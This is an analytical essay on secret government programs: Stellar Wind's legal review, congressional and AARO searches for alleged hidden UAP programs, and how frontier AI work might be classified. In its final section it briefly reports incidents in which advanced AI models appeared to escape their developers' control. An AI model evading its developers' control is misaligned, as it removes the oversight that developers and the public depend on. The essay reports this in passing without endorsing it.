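Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Mueller wrote one by hand at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12. Later that morning Bush spoke to Comey and then to Mueller. Comey thought the President had not been fully informed about the dispute. Mueller said he was considering resigning if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without the Attorney General's agreement, and Bush told him to work out the legal problems with Comey. On March 16, Gonzales wrote to Comey that the President had "addressed definitively" the interpretation of the law. The next day, Bush changed some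 of the disputed activities and stopped others.

Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin had objected to only some of the program's activities. The inspectors general did not identify the activities Bush stopped in their unclassified report, but these did not include the interception of international calls, which became public in 2005. The most likely candidate is bulk collection of Internet metadata, because it was the first part of the program that the NSA moved to a court order, in July 2004.

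### What changed afterwards

On May 6, 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin completed a 108-page opinion on everything the program then did. They argued that Congress had authorized targeted surveillance of al-Qaeda when it authorized military force, so they did not have to rely mainly on the claim that a president can override FISA. NSA officials could comment on the draft. The opinion let the White House keep much of the program on a legal basis that more people had examined.

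Between July 2004 and January 2007, the NSA moved the remaining collection in stages to four court orders. The court scrutinized the collection more closely than the White House had. After the NSA violated the July 2004 order, the court required the Deputy Secretary of Defense to explain the violations, according to the Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009).

Court supervision did not solve everything, because the judges still depended on what the NSA told them. In January 2009, the Justice Department told the court for the first time that the NSA had wrongly described a list of telephone numbers it compared with the collected records. The NSA had said it had good reason to link every number on the list to terrorism, but it had not checked most of them against that standard.

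The last of Bush's orders expired on February 1, 2007. In 2008, Congress amended FISA and gave the NSA wider authority over international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged in 2005. His administration had missed a chance to ask for new powers in September 2001, when the House intelligence committee asked for the NSA's help with an amendment. The NSA's general counsel wrote to Gonzales about it, but investigators found no record of a reply. Some anecdotal evidence suggested that officials feared that a public debate would expose intelligence methods.

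### The inspectors general's judgment and Hayden's defense

The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, made the harshest criticism. In the joint unclassified report, he called relying on one lawyer for the first legal assessment "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the lack of review had contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed. He said the White House's restrictions had undermined the Justice Department's ability to do its job. He also said Ashcroft was responsible for getting more lawyers involved, but could not determine how hard Ashcroft had tried.

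Gonzales disputed part of this, saying that Ashcroft could decide how to meet his obligations as Attorney General. He recalled Ashcroft complaining only that it was "inconvenient" not to have his deputy or chief of staff involved. But the White House had not approved Ashcroft's request to admit them, so he could not choose his own advisers. He could have refused to sign, but apparently did not try this until March 2004.

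The NSA's inspector general was much less critical of how the agency had run the program. He found no intentional misuse, and in a 2006 review he estimated with 95 percent confidence that the NSA had good grounds for at least 95 percent of the domestic phone numbers and Internet addresses it had targeted for interception. These findings are reassuring about the NSA's discipline, but he was testing whether its staff had followed Bush's orders, not whether the orders were legal.

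Hayden has defended the program partly by saying that FISA was too slow for the threat. The NSA had found that getting court approval and starting collection took four to six weeks on average, and more than a day even in an emergency. This is a good argument for faster surveillance, but it does not explain why Yoo's colleagues couldn't read his opinion, since checking it would not have delayed any interception once the program had started.

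Hayden also had reasons for keeping the list short at first. He thought it would have been inappropriate to admit the NSA's inspector general before anyone knew how long the program would last, and he later had to "make a case" to the White House for admitting him. People at the agency first expected the program to end soon. That explanation weakened with each renewal, and by August 2002 Bush had been renewing the orders for about ten months.

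The program needed secrecy because al-Qaeda could have changed its habits if it had learned which communications the NSA could reach, and newspapers did eventually reveal part of the program. But restricting access so narrowly weakened the legal advice and reduced the program's intelligence value. CIA officers told their inspector general that too few of their working-level colleagues had access to make full use of the program. FBI agents complained that leads came with too little detail. Fine concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though it had helped in some investigations.

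Hayden's claim that he kept Congress informed is partly true. He and his successor gave about 49 briefings to members and staff, and he recalled that nobody ever suggested stopping the program. But only 17 of the briefings took place before the press reports of December 2005. By the first one, on October 25, 2001, the program had been running for almost three weeks and Yoo had not yet finished an opinion on it, so there was no written legal analysis of the actual program for the four members present to request.

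The briefing on March 10, 2004, is the strongest evidence against relying on congressional leaders as a check. At the briefing, the leaders were deciding whether to support a program that the Justice Department thought was partly illegal, but none of the lawyers who held this view was there. Gonzales testified that the leaders had agreed that the program should continue. Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who had attended, denied that there had been a consensus. The inspectors general did not interview the congressional leaders to settle the question.

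The defense that a judge knew about the program is even weaker. Lamberth heard about it nearly four months after it began, and Ashcroft told him that the court was not being asked to approve it. Ashcroft said he had relied on Yoo's advice, and Yoo explained the law to Lamberth. When Kollar-Kotelly later asked about the President's authority, she was shown a letter signed by Yoo. She had to read it at the White House and could not keep a copy, and she told investigators that it did not analyze the specifics of the program.

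### Who picks the reviewer

The Attorney General's approval was not legally required. Gonzales told the inspectors general that it "added value" by reassuring the NSA, and that it would help for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the program. The approval also reassured the companies, because the NSA mentioned in its letters asking for their help that the Attorney General had found the program lawful. Ashcroft had relied on Yoo's opinion, which almost nobody else could read, so the companies were indirectly relying on it too.

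This suggests a general weakness in compartments. The people who control an access list can formally satisfy a requirement for legal review while choosing the reviewer, and can then show the approval to people who are not allowed to see the reasoning. Current Pentagon rules require the General Counsel to review plans for new SAPs, which is better than leaving the choice of office open. But the Attorney General was also the obvious official to approve Bush's orders, and he lacked staff who could check the work.

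Choosing the reviewer did not guarantee the White House the answer it wanted, however. It picked Philbin to replace Yoo, and Philbin started the reassessment. He could then bring in Goldsmith, who brought in Comey, and together they were harder to dismiss than a single lawyer would have been. When they refused to approve the order, the White House had a different lawyer, Gonzales, approve it instead.

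None of the government lawyers had the legal power to stop the program. Goldsmith advised Comey on March 12, 2004, that the President's decision about its legality bound the whole executive branch, and Comey let the FBI continue to cooperate. Bush seems to have backed down mainly because Mueller and several senior Justice Department officials were prepared to resign. In 2002, probably only Ashcroft, Yoo, Baker or someone at the FBI could have resigned over the program, because nobody else in the department knew about it.

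## Can Congress verify whether a hidden program exists?

The investigators who reviewed Stellar Wind started with a program everyone agreed was real. Congress has a harder job when a witness describes a secret program and every agency that might run it denies it exists. It has recently faced this problem with unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the government's current name for UFOs. Some witnesses say that officials and contractors have recovered crashed craft and hidden the work from Congress. The inquiries into these claims are a useful test of oversight whether or not any craft came from another world.

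### What Grusch saw and what he was told

David Grusch was an intelligence officer for 14 years, most recently at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. From 2019 to 2021 he served on the Pentagon's UAP Task Force, whose director asked him to identify every SAP and controlled access program (CAP) that the task force needed to see. He testified under oath on July 26, 2023, that during this work he learned of a decades-old program to retrieve and reverse-engineer crashed UAP. Officials refused his request for access to it, according to the hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2023).

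Grusch alleged that the government holds craft of "nonhuman" origin and that officials have run programs without telling Congress. The second allegation could be true even if the first is false, since officials could be hiding something like a study of a crashed foreign drone. A committee could therefore investigate the secrecy without determining whether the government holds alien craft.

Most of his evidence came from other people. He told the subcommittee that he was "speaking to the facts as I have been told them", and that he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years. Some of them had shown him photographs and documents. He knew firsthand that officials had refused him access, and he had seen satellite and other imagery he could not explain. The refusal is weak evidence, because the staff of an ordinary SAP would also turn away anyone they thought had no need to know.

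He was more specific about the money, saying that officials misappropriated funds meant for other programs and that contractors overcharged the government and used the surplus. He connected the overcharging to independent research and development, which a company starts on its own initiative and whose costs it can partly recover through the overhead on its government contracts. An auditor could look for both misappropriation and overcharging.

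He was less reliable on the law. He testified that the Gang of Eight must be told about a waived SAP, but under section 119 that information goes to the leaders of the defense committees. The Speaker of the House could therefore be unaware of a program without anyone having broken the rules.

Grusch had taken his complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general in May 2022. He said he gave the inspector general the exact locations of the craft and sent people with firsthand knowledge to make their own disclosures. He also spent more than 11 hours with the two intelligence committees. The Debrief, the website that first published his story, reported that the inspector general had found the complaint "credible and urgent". That is roughly the test for sending a complaint to Congress, so it did not mean the inspector general had found a hidden program.

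### Hearings and closed doors

Grusch testified to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee, which is not one of the committees with routine access to SAPs or CAPs. Representative Anna Paulina Luna said that members could not get a classified briefing with him beforehand because it was difficult to arrange his temporary clearance. Representative Tim Burchett said that he, Luna and Matt Gaetz had been "basically turned away at one point" when they went to Eglin Air Force Base for answers about UAP.

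In the open session, Grusch repeatedly said that he could give details only in private, including the names of the programs, the companies involved and the methods officials had used to avoid oversight. When Burchett asked whether members could hear all this in a secure room, Grusch replied, "Sure, if you had the appropriate accesses." To check his claims, most of the members present would have had to ask the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies for access, and these were the institutions he was accusing.

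In January 2024, the intelligence community's inspector general privately briefed members of the House Oversight Committee, who had mixed views afterward of how much they had learned. The committee continued to hold public hearings, including one in November 2024 that dealt partly with undisclosed spending on UAP programs (House Oversight Committee, *Hearing Wrap Up*, 2024) and one in September 2025 on whistleblower protection and the openness of the Pentagon's UAP office (House Oversight Committee, *Hearing Wrap Up*, 2025).

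The intelligence committees were better placed than the Oversight Committee to check Grusch's claims, because they had his details and the right to ask about CAPs. They could have checked and found nothing, or found something they could not discuss, and members of the Oversight Committee would have had trouble telling which.

### What Congress wrote into law

Congress also tried to create an office of its own design within the executive branch to search for hidden programs. In response to the defense authorization act for 2022, the Pentagon established the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) in July 2022 to investigate UAP reports. The law requires intelligence agencies to give AARO their UAP data immediately. People bound by secrecy agreements may report UAP programs to AARO without breaking those agreements. If a report concerns a SAP that officials have not clearly disclosed to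 the defense or intelligence committees, the Secretary of Defense must tell those committees within 72 hours.

These powers are strong on paper, but they depend on the word "UAP". An agency that called its project "foreign materials analysis" could claim in good faith that it had no UAP data to hand over.

The intelligence authorization act for 2024 also bars agencies from spending funds it authorizes on UAP work under special or restricted access unless the Director of National Intelligence has given Congress the details. Contractors may not charge the government for independent research on UAP unless they make the information available to Congress, which addresses one of the routes that Grusch described. Someone already hiding a program in violation of section 119 would presumably ignore this law too, but an auditor could use it to question a payment without having to prove what the program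 was for.

The most ambitious proposal was the UAP Disclosure Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds introduced in 2023. They modeled it on the 1992 law that opened the government's files on President Kennedy's assassination. A review board appointed by the President would have decided which UAP records to release. The government would also have used eminent domain to take any recovered technology of unknown origin from private owners.

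The Senate passed the proposal as part of its defense bill, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the board and the eminent-domain clause. They kept a UAP collection at the National Archives. Agencies must identify their UAP records and send copies to it, with a presumption that the public will eventually see them. Without the board, the agencies decide which of their records count as UAP records. In May 2026, supporters were still asking Congress to pass the full act, according to UAP Events' *Push for UAP (UFO) Transparency Intensifies* (2026), a press release for a campaign event.

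### How the resolution office searched

Congress had also ordered AARO to write a history of the government's dealings with UAP. The first volume came out on March 8, 2024 (McClellan, 2024, *DoD's UFO Office Releases Historical Record Report*). The volume is the most detailed public answer to the claims about hidden programs.

The All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO)'s *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024) describes a search of classified and unclassified archives, a review of about two dozen official investigations since 1945, and interviews with about 30 people. AARO gave priority to witnesses who claimed firsthand knowledge, and many of the others were referred by congressional staff or earlier witnesses. It tried to match each alleged program to a real one by name, description, place and date, under an agreement with the offices that control SAPs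 and CAPs at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. It also questioned executives and senior engineers at companies the witnesses had named.

In its summary, AARO claimed "full, unrestricted access" from all organizations, but in the chapter on sensitive programs it claimed full access to all "pertinent" programs. The difference matters if the offices holding the lists decided what was pertinent, and AARO did not explain who decided.

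Grusch had interviewed a few of the same witnesses as AARO, and he told the subcommittee that AARO's director, Sean Kirkpatrick, was wrong to say there was no credible evidence. But AARO could get access to the programs the witnesses named, and Grusch, by his own account, could not. That is a good reason to prefer AARO's conclusions about those programs.

### What it found

AARO found no evidence that the government or any company had recovered or reverse-engineered extraterrestrial technology. It concluded that its witnesses had mostly come across real secret programs and misunderstood them. Only one had been read in to a program they described as UAP-related, and that witness had limited access to a real program without knowing its full details.

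The evidence behind the individual findings varies a lot:

| Claim | AARO's finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A witness saw an object with strange flight characteristics at a military site | The military was testing an aircraft or similar platform there, protected by an unrelated SAP | Match of time, place and characteristics |
| A private group held metal from a crashed craft | It was an ordinary alloy, mostly magnesium | Laboratory analysis |
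| A leaked 1961 intelligence estimate discussed UFO crashes | The document was not authentic | Comparison with real estimates, and searches by the CIA and NSA |
| A military officer had touched an alien spacecraft | He had once touched an F-117 and did not recall the conversation | His signed statement |
| A CIA official blocked the return of crash material to the government | He knew nothing about any such material | His signed statement |
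| Aerospace companies had alien technology | AARO found no evidence of it | Executives' denials on the record |

The test match, the alloy and the forged document are good evidence, because the results could have gone the other way. The denials are much weaker evidence, because an executive who was hiding a spacecraft would deny it just as an honest one would, unless the risk of being caught in a false statement deterred them.

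AARO also offered an explanation for stories about secrecy agreements that threatened people with death. It found none specific to UAP, but ordinary secrecy agreements commonly cite the espionage law, which allows the death penalty for passing defense secrets to a foreign country. A frightened employee could easily have remembered that clause as a threat tied to one program.

The most useful findings for the study of SAPs are about programs that were proposed as SAPs but never approved. In 2009, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began a $22 million project on future aerospace threats at the request of Senator Harry Reid. The contractor also investigated UFO reports and supposed paranormal events at a property in Utah without the agency's specific authorization. In June 2009, Reid asked the Pentagon to make the project a SAP. The Deputy Secretary of Defense refused on the advice of the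 under secretary for intelligence, and the project ended in 2012.

Its supporters then took the idea to the Department of Homeland Security under the name KONA BLUE. They believed other parts of the government were hiding alien craft, and they wanted a SAP that could receive the material and put it under proper congressional oversight. They planned to interview retired officials to find out where it was. The department officially requested a prospective SAP, but its leaders rejected the proposal for lacking merit. AARO concluded nobody had collected any craft or bodies, and that KONA BLUE's advocates had only assumed they existed.

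KONA BLUE was a proposed SAP that some of AARO's witnesses described as a real compartment for hiding "non-human biologics". Official documents did give it a codename and list "biological samples" among the things to be located, so someone who saw only part of the file could have honestly made that mistake. Congress was not told about the proposal at the time because it never became a SAP. The Deputy Secretary of Defense notified Congress only after the file came to light.

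AARO also confirmed that in 2021 officials had expanded a real CAP to cover the reverse-engineering of UAP. AARO concluded that they had no evidence to justify the expansion and that the CAP never recovered anything. The appropriate committees received notice, and the intelligence agencies later ended the program. Both Grusch's supporters and his critics can cite this case, because a compartment with the mission that witnesses described did exist, but AARO found it and found no UAP material in it.

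### What a clean search is worth

A search that finds nothing should lower the probability that a program exists, and a simple formula gives the amount. Let p be the probability that the program exists before anyone looks, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. There are two ways to find nothing. Either there is no program, with probability 1 − p, or there is one and the search missed it, with probability p(1 − d). These add up to 1 − pd. The probability that the program exists after a clean search is therefore:

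p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

As an invented example, suppose Congress received 1,000 allegations of hidden programs and 200 were true, so p is 0.2. A search with d = 0.9 would find 180 of the real programs and come back clean in the other 820 cases, 20 of which (about 0.02) would involve a real program. With d = 0.5, the search would find 100 and come back clean in 900 cases, 100 of which (about 0.11) would involve a real program.

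| Probability before the search (invented) | After a clean search with d = 0.5 | After a clean search with d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Two people can therefore read the same report, agree about how good the search was, and still disagree about whether the program exists. Someone who initially put the probability at 0.8 has reason to keep asking questions even after a good search, while someone who put it at 0.01 would reasonably have stopped asking before the search began.

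The formula treats d as one number, but AARO's chance of finding a program must have depended on how its owners had hidden it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the initial 0.2 consists of 0.1 for a program that appears on the control offices' lists and 0.1 for one that does not. If the search finds a listed program nine times in ten and an unlisted one only once in ten, the probability that a program exists after a clean search is again about 0.11, but nine-tenths of that is now the probability of an unlisted program. The clean search nearly rules out a listed program but barely changes the probability of an unlisted one, which is the kind Grusch alleged.

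AARO used lists but also followed witnesses' claims to people, companies and pieces of metal, so it had some chance of finding a program that no control office knew about. My guess is that d was high for programs that witnesses described in enough detail to trace, and much lower for programs they did not know about. A second search through the same offices would add little, because it would probably miss the same things. A search by people with different access would help more. In the invented example, an independent search with d = 0.5 would cut the probability from 0.11 to about 0.06.

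Congress could do part of that itself. AARO reported that all the real programs its witnesses named had been properly disclosed to the defense committees, the intelligence committees or both. The committees could compare AARO's list with the reports they have received, though for a waived SAP only the committee leaders and a few staff could do so. This would directly test the allegation about secrecy without having to settle the claims about spacecraft.

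### Critics, and a real deception

One objection is that the search is unfinished. AARO left some claims for a second volume, including accounts from five former Air Force members who had worked around nuclear missile sites and reported UAP sightings or unexplained failures there. Congress had set a deadline of 540 days after it passed the law in December 2022. Public, an outlet highly critical of AARO, reported in *Department Of War Denies Existence Of Video* that the second volume was more than two years late by June 2026. Public also objected that the first volume left out a significant amount of relevant information.

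Later reporting partly supported that objection. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* that AARO had uncovered deliberate deception by military officers but left it out of the 2024 report. In one case from the 1980s, an Air Force colonel trying to keep the F-117 secret gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the test site in Nevada.

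The Journal also reported that for decades, some new commanders in the Air Force's secret programs were briefed, with a photograph, on a project to reverse-engineer an antigravity craft. They had to sign a secrecy agreement. The project was fake, apparently a kind of hazing, but many of the officers never learned this. The Defense Secretary's office ordered an end to the practice in 2023. A Pentagon spokeswoman acknowledged that AARO had found evidence of fake program materials and said it had left this out of its report because its investigation was not complete.

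An officer who received the fake briefing could testify truthfully, under oath and from firsthand experience, that he had been read in to a program on alien technology. Even firsthand testimony about a compartment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the witness also handled something that an investigator can examine. The fake briefing also gives an innocent explanation for why so many credible people believe in the program.

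On the other side, the Pentagon's denials come from an institution whose officers had faked evidence on the same subject. In a passage of its 2024 report headed "Perceived Deception", AARO traced public suspicion partly to comments by early Air Force investigators. The passage gave no indication that some of the deception was real. Leaving out the details of an unfinished inquiry is defensible, but AARO could have mentioned that the inquiry existed.

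Other critics allege a continuing campaign. Tim Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral, told a House hearing of a disinformation effort that included personal attacks meant to discredit UAP whistleblowers (Gallaudet (2024)). Grusch also testified that former colleagues and superiors had suffered reprisals, and that an investigation into his treatment was still open. Reprisals would not prove that a hidden program exists, because officials might equally retaliate against someone who had embarrassed them or mishandled an unrelated secret.

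### The files released in 2026

The search became more public in 2026, when President Trump ordered the release of government records on UAP and "alien and extraterrestrial life". The first files appeared in May, and the Pentagon promised more "on a rolling basis" (ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies*, 2026). Officials said the files concerned unresolved cases, some of which might lack the data needed to explain them (Hindustan Times' *US govt releases UFO files showing multiple never-seen-before unidentified objects*).

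By September the Pentagon had published 447 files in six batches. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Releases New Batch of Declassified UAP Files* reported that the Pentagon had also opened a protected channel for current and former staff to share defense information about UAP. The channel might reveal a program that nobody had named to AARO. The published files are a poor way to find one because the agencies choose what to look for and what to release.

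Requests for particular records work better, because an agency has to produce the record, refuse, or say that it can't find it. In March 2026, eight members of Congress asked for 51 records that they believed the Pentagon and intelligence agencies held. Luna gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth until April 14 to release 46 videos. He missed the deadline, but the Pentagon published them in May. Officials cautioned that the chain of custody for several items was not fully confirmed, according to *Πεντάγωνο* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ.

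Grusch returned to the question of money in June, alleging that intelligence agencies had "slush funds" worth billions of dollars a year outside normal oversight. He also said, without giving evidence, that the government knew of several alien species, according to Fox News' *UFO whistleblower claims billions in secret spending hidden from Congress*. The claim about money is much easier to check, since a program has to pay its staff. But the Pentagon had failed seven consecutive annual audits, which its officials blame on old problems with tracking assets. Those failures are not evidence of a slush fund, but they make it harder to rule one out from the accounts.

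A batch of UFO files released on November 20 included a Pentagon contractor's plans for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue" that it was seeking, according to CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026). This resembles KONA BLUE, in which people also planned storage for things they did not have.

On the same day, five members of Congress from both parties wrote to the DIA about six documents it had withheld. Two are intelligence reports on a 2023 encounter in which someone allegedly filmed black triangular objects about 100 feet across. The other four concern Soviet research. The Pentagon could not find the video, and the members accepted that it might never have existed, but they still wanted the written reports.

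The DIA had refused, calling the documents "unfinished intelligence". The members replied that this label "should not operate as an indefinite shield" against Congress and set a deadline of December 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Demands Six Withheld UFO Files Including Reports of 100-Foot Black Triangles* (2026). The agency is right that raw reports can be wrong and that publishing them could mislead people, but that is a much weaker reason to keep them from members with the right clearances, who could read them in a secure room and ask the people who wrote them what they had seen.

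## Could frontier AI work be placed in such a program?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. The Navy commissioned the A-12 and the NSA ran Stellar Wind, but companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop frontier models largely with private money and sell access to the public. To put any of this work into a SAP, officials would first have to find a part that they are allowed to classify.

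### The ownership test

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A model that a company trained on its own data at its own expense meets none of these conditions, even if a leak would do great damage.

"Control" is the word most open to argument. The order defines it as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. An agency that borrows a company's model for a month of tests did not originate the model and can't decide who else may use it, so it would hardly have control. The government could classify the model if it bought it outright, but a license to use it, which is more common, probably isn't enough.

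Companies can't classify their own work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, part of the security rules for contractors, reserves original classification decisions for government officials authorized in writing. An AI company that wanted to keep regulators away from a worrying model could call it a trade secret but could not place it in a SAP.

Under *Proprietary information*, a NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, if NASA rejects a company's proposal but thinks its contents would deserve classification under government jurisdiction, it should advise the company why safeguarding them would be appropriate. NASA may withhold the explanation on security grounds. The rule does not let NASA classify the proposal.

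One provision of the 2009 order seems to reach further. Government contractors who produce information they think needs classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If an AI company with a Pentagon contract found during its ordinary commercial research that a new model could break into military networks, the provision could require the company to guard the finding temporarily. The agency would still have to meet the ownership test before classifying it, and a discovery made outside the contract would probably fail that test.

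### How private work comes within reach

The simplest route is a contract. If the Pentagon pays a lab to build a version of its model that plans air raids, that version is produced for the government, which may classify it. The lab's original general model and existing methods remain private.

Officials may have grounds to classify a model trained on classified government data even if the government didn't pay for it. Under the 2009 order, people who reproduce, extract or summarize classified information must carry its markings over to the new material. The order's drafters had documents in mind, and a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are not a summary in the ordinary sense. But a model trained on surveillance reports might repeat parts of them to anyone who asked the right question, so treating its weights as classified seems the only safe course.

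The government could also train a model itself. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), lets agencies develop AI internally where commercial products don't meet their needs. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities able to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The government would clearly own a model that its staff trained from scratch on its own machines, but those staff would have to match the companies' expertise.

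The fourth route is testing, which leaves the model in private hands. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model for up to 30 days of government access before they release it to other trusted partners. The government produces the test results, so it can classify them even though it doesn't own the model.

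A company can therefore know less about its own product than the government does. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", but *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) points out that developers without clearances may never learn the results. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the "covered frontier model" designation itself as classified, but the order's text applies "classified" only to the benchmarking process. If the broader reading is right, a company might not be able to tell its customers that its model had been designated.

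All four routes depend to some degree on consent. The June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and the memorandum offers security partnerships to "willing" companies.

### Two laws that go further

Congress has passed two laws that let the government impose secrecy on private work it does not own and did not fund, but neither law fits frontier AI well.

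The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers "Restricted Data", which is information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, without any official's decision. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided how far the law can go.

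An ordinary AI model is not Restricted Data. A model that a laboratory had trained on weapon designs would contain Restricted Data, and if a commercial model produced a usable design from public physics, that design would arguably be Restricted Data too. Even then, the law would cover the nuclear information and perhaps the copy of the model that held it, but not the methods for training models.

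Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if an agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even when the government has no property interest in it. The order normally lasts a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. The order does not by itself make the invention classified.

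A lab can largely avoid this law by not applying for a patent. Weights and training recipes are more valuable as trade secrets anyway. Congress would need to pass a new law to make private model weights secret from birth, as nuclear designs are.

### Which parts could be secret

"Frontier AI work" covers several kinds of information, and the ownership test treats them differently.

| Part of the work | Could the government classify it? |
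|---|---|
| Weights of a company's general model | Not unless the government buys or commissions the model |
| Weights trained further on classified data | Yes, if they could reveal the data |
| Training data | Yes for the government's data, no for the company's own |
| Capabilities | Yes for what government tests reveal, generally no for what the company learns itself |
| Uses | Yes for military plans and intelligence work |
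| Evaluation results | Yes for the government's tests, no for the company's private ones |
| Safety measures | Only those the government devises or pays for |
| The partnership | Yes, because the contract is the government's own information |

A model's capabilities are the hardest thing to keep secret. In June, Senator Mark Warner told an open hearing that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, as his source, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). An anonymous official had given the Associated Press a milder account, in which the model identified weaknesses during a testing exercise. Officials could reasonably classify which systems were weak and how, but they could do little to hide that Mythos was good at finding flaws, because Anthropic was already letting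 a group of large companies use it to check their own software for them.

The government can also restrict a private model without classifying anything. Blaze News reported that days after the June order, the government limited foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and the company temporarily disabled the model. The June memorandum offers companies help with vetting staff, guarding data centers and stopping distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. A lab that accepted all this help might look much like a SAP contractor from the inside. But the help alone would not create a SAP, so the laws requiring reports to Congress on SAPs would not apply.

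Classified AI work would still have to pass the usual test for a SAP, which includes showing that ordinary handling isn't enough. That case would be fairly strong for a frontier model's weights. A spy who steals drawings of a stealth aircraft has to build the aircraft, but a spy who copies the weights has the whole model and needs only computers to run it. The case would be much weaker for, for example, a model that drafts logistics reports on classified shipments.

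The 2009 order's time limits fit AI poorly. If officials can't set an earlier date for declassification, they normally set it at ten years, and they can choose up to 25. A frontier model may be out of date within a year or two, but the data inside it could stay sensitive for much longer.

### Models on classified networks

The government already uses frontier models for secret work. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *OpenAI strikes deal with US Department of War* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance, required human responsibility for the use of force, and limited deployment to cloud networks. The department later announced agreements with seven companies, including SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to put AI tools on its Impact Level 6 and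 7 networks. MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms* describes these networks as the department's highest-security environments.

Running a commercial chatbot on a classified network does not make the model itself secret, and thousands of people may use it there. Staff in a SAP could use the same chatbot. Their questions and its answers would need SAP protection, but the model would remain a product that anyone could buy.

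Training on classified data would change this. In March, a defense official described the Pentagon's plan for such training to MIT Technology Review, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train a copy of a model in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearances. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the training worked.

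If a model is trained on data from several programs, anyone who can question it may be able to extract material from programs they have not been read in to. The Pentagon could train a separate version for each compartment, or limit a combined version to people with access to all of them. Separate versions would each learn from less data, and a combined version would have few users, so an AI SAP may be less useful than its sponsors hope.

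### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's models were widely used on classified systems until the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to other companies' models by September 10 (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

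Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Michael said that a court in Northern California had decided one case but that a second, before the federal appeals court in Washington, mattered more. The appeals court had not suspended the designation, and he expected a ruling within a month or two.

The dispute showed that the Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but could cut the company off and discourage others from dealing with it on defense contracts. The White House later told agencies, in its June memorandum, to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A lab that put a version of its model into a SAP would presumably agree to such a clause in its contract, and few of its employees would have enough access to see how the military used the model.

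### The unpublished framework of August

On August 3, the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day it discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported. This followed several incidents in which advanced models appeared to have escaped their developers' control. Tucker (2026) called the result "secret safety measures" in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

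"Secret" here seems to mean unpublished. The June order calls for a classified benchmarking process, but it does not require classification of the framework that tells companies how to take part. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only participating companies will know the details. People in the industry told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026) that companies officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the framework. Officials would probably not want that effect, and they were also planning a public event to promote the framework.

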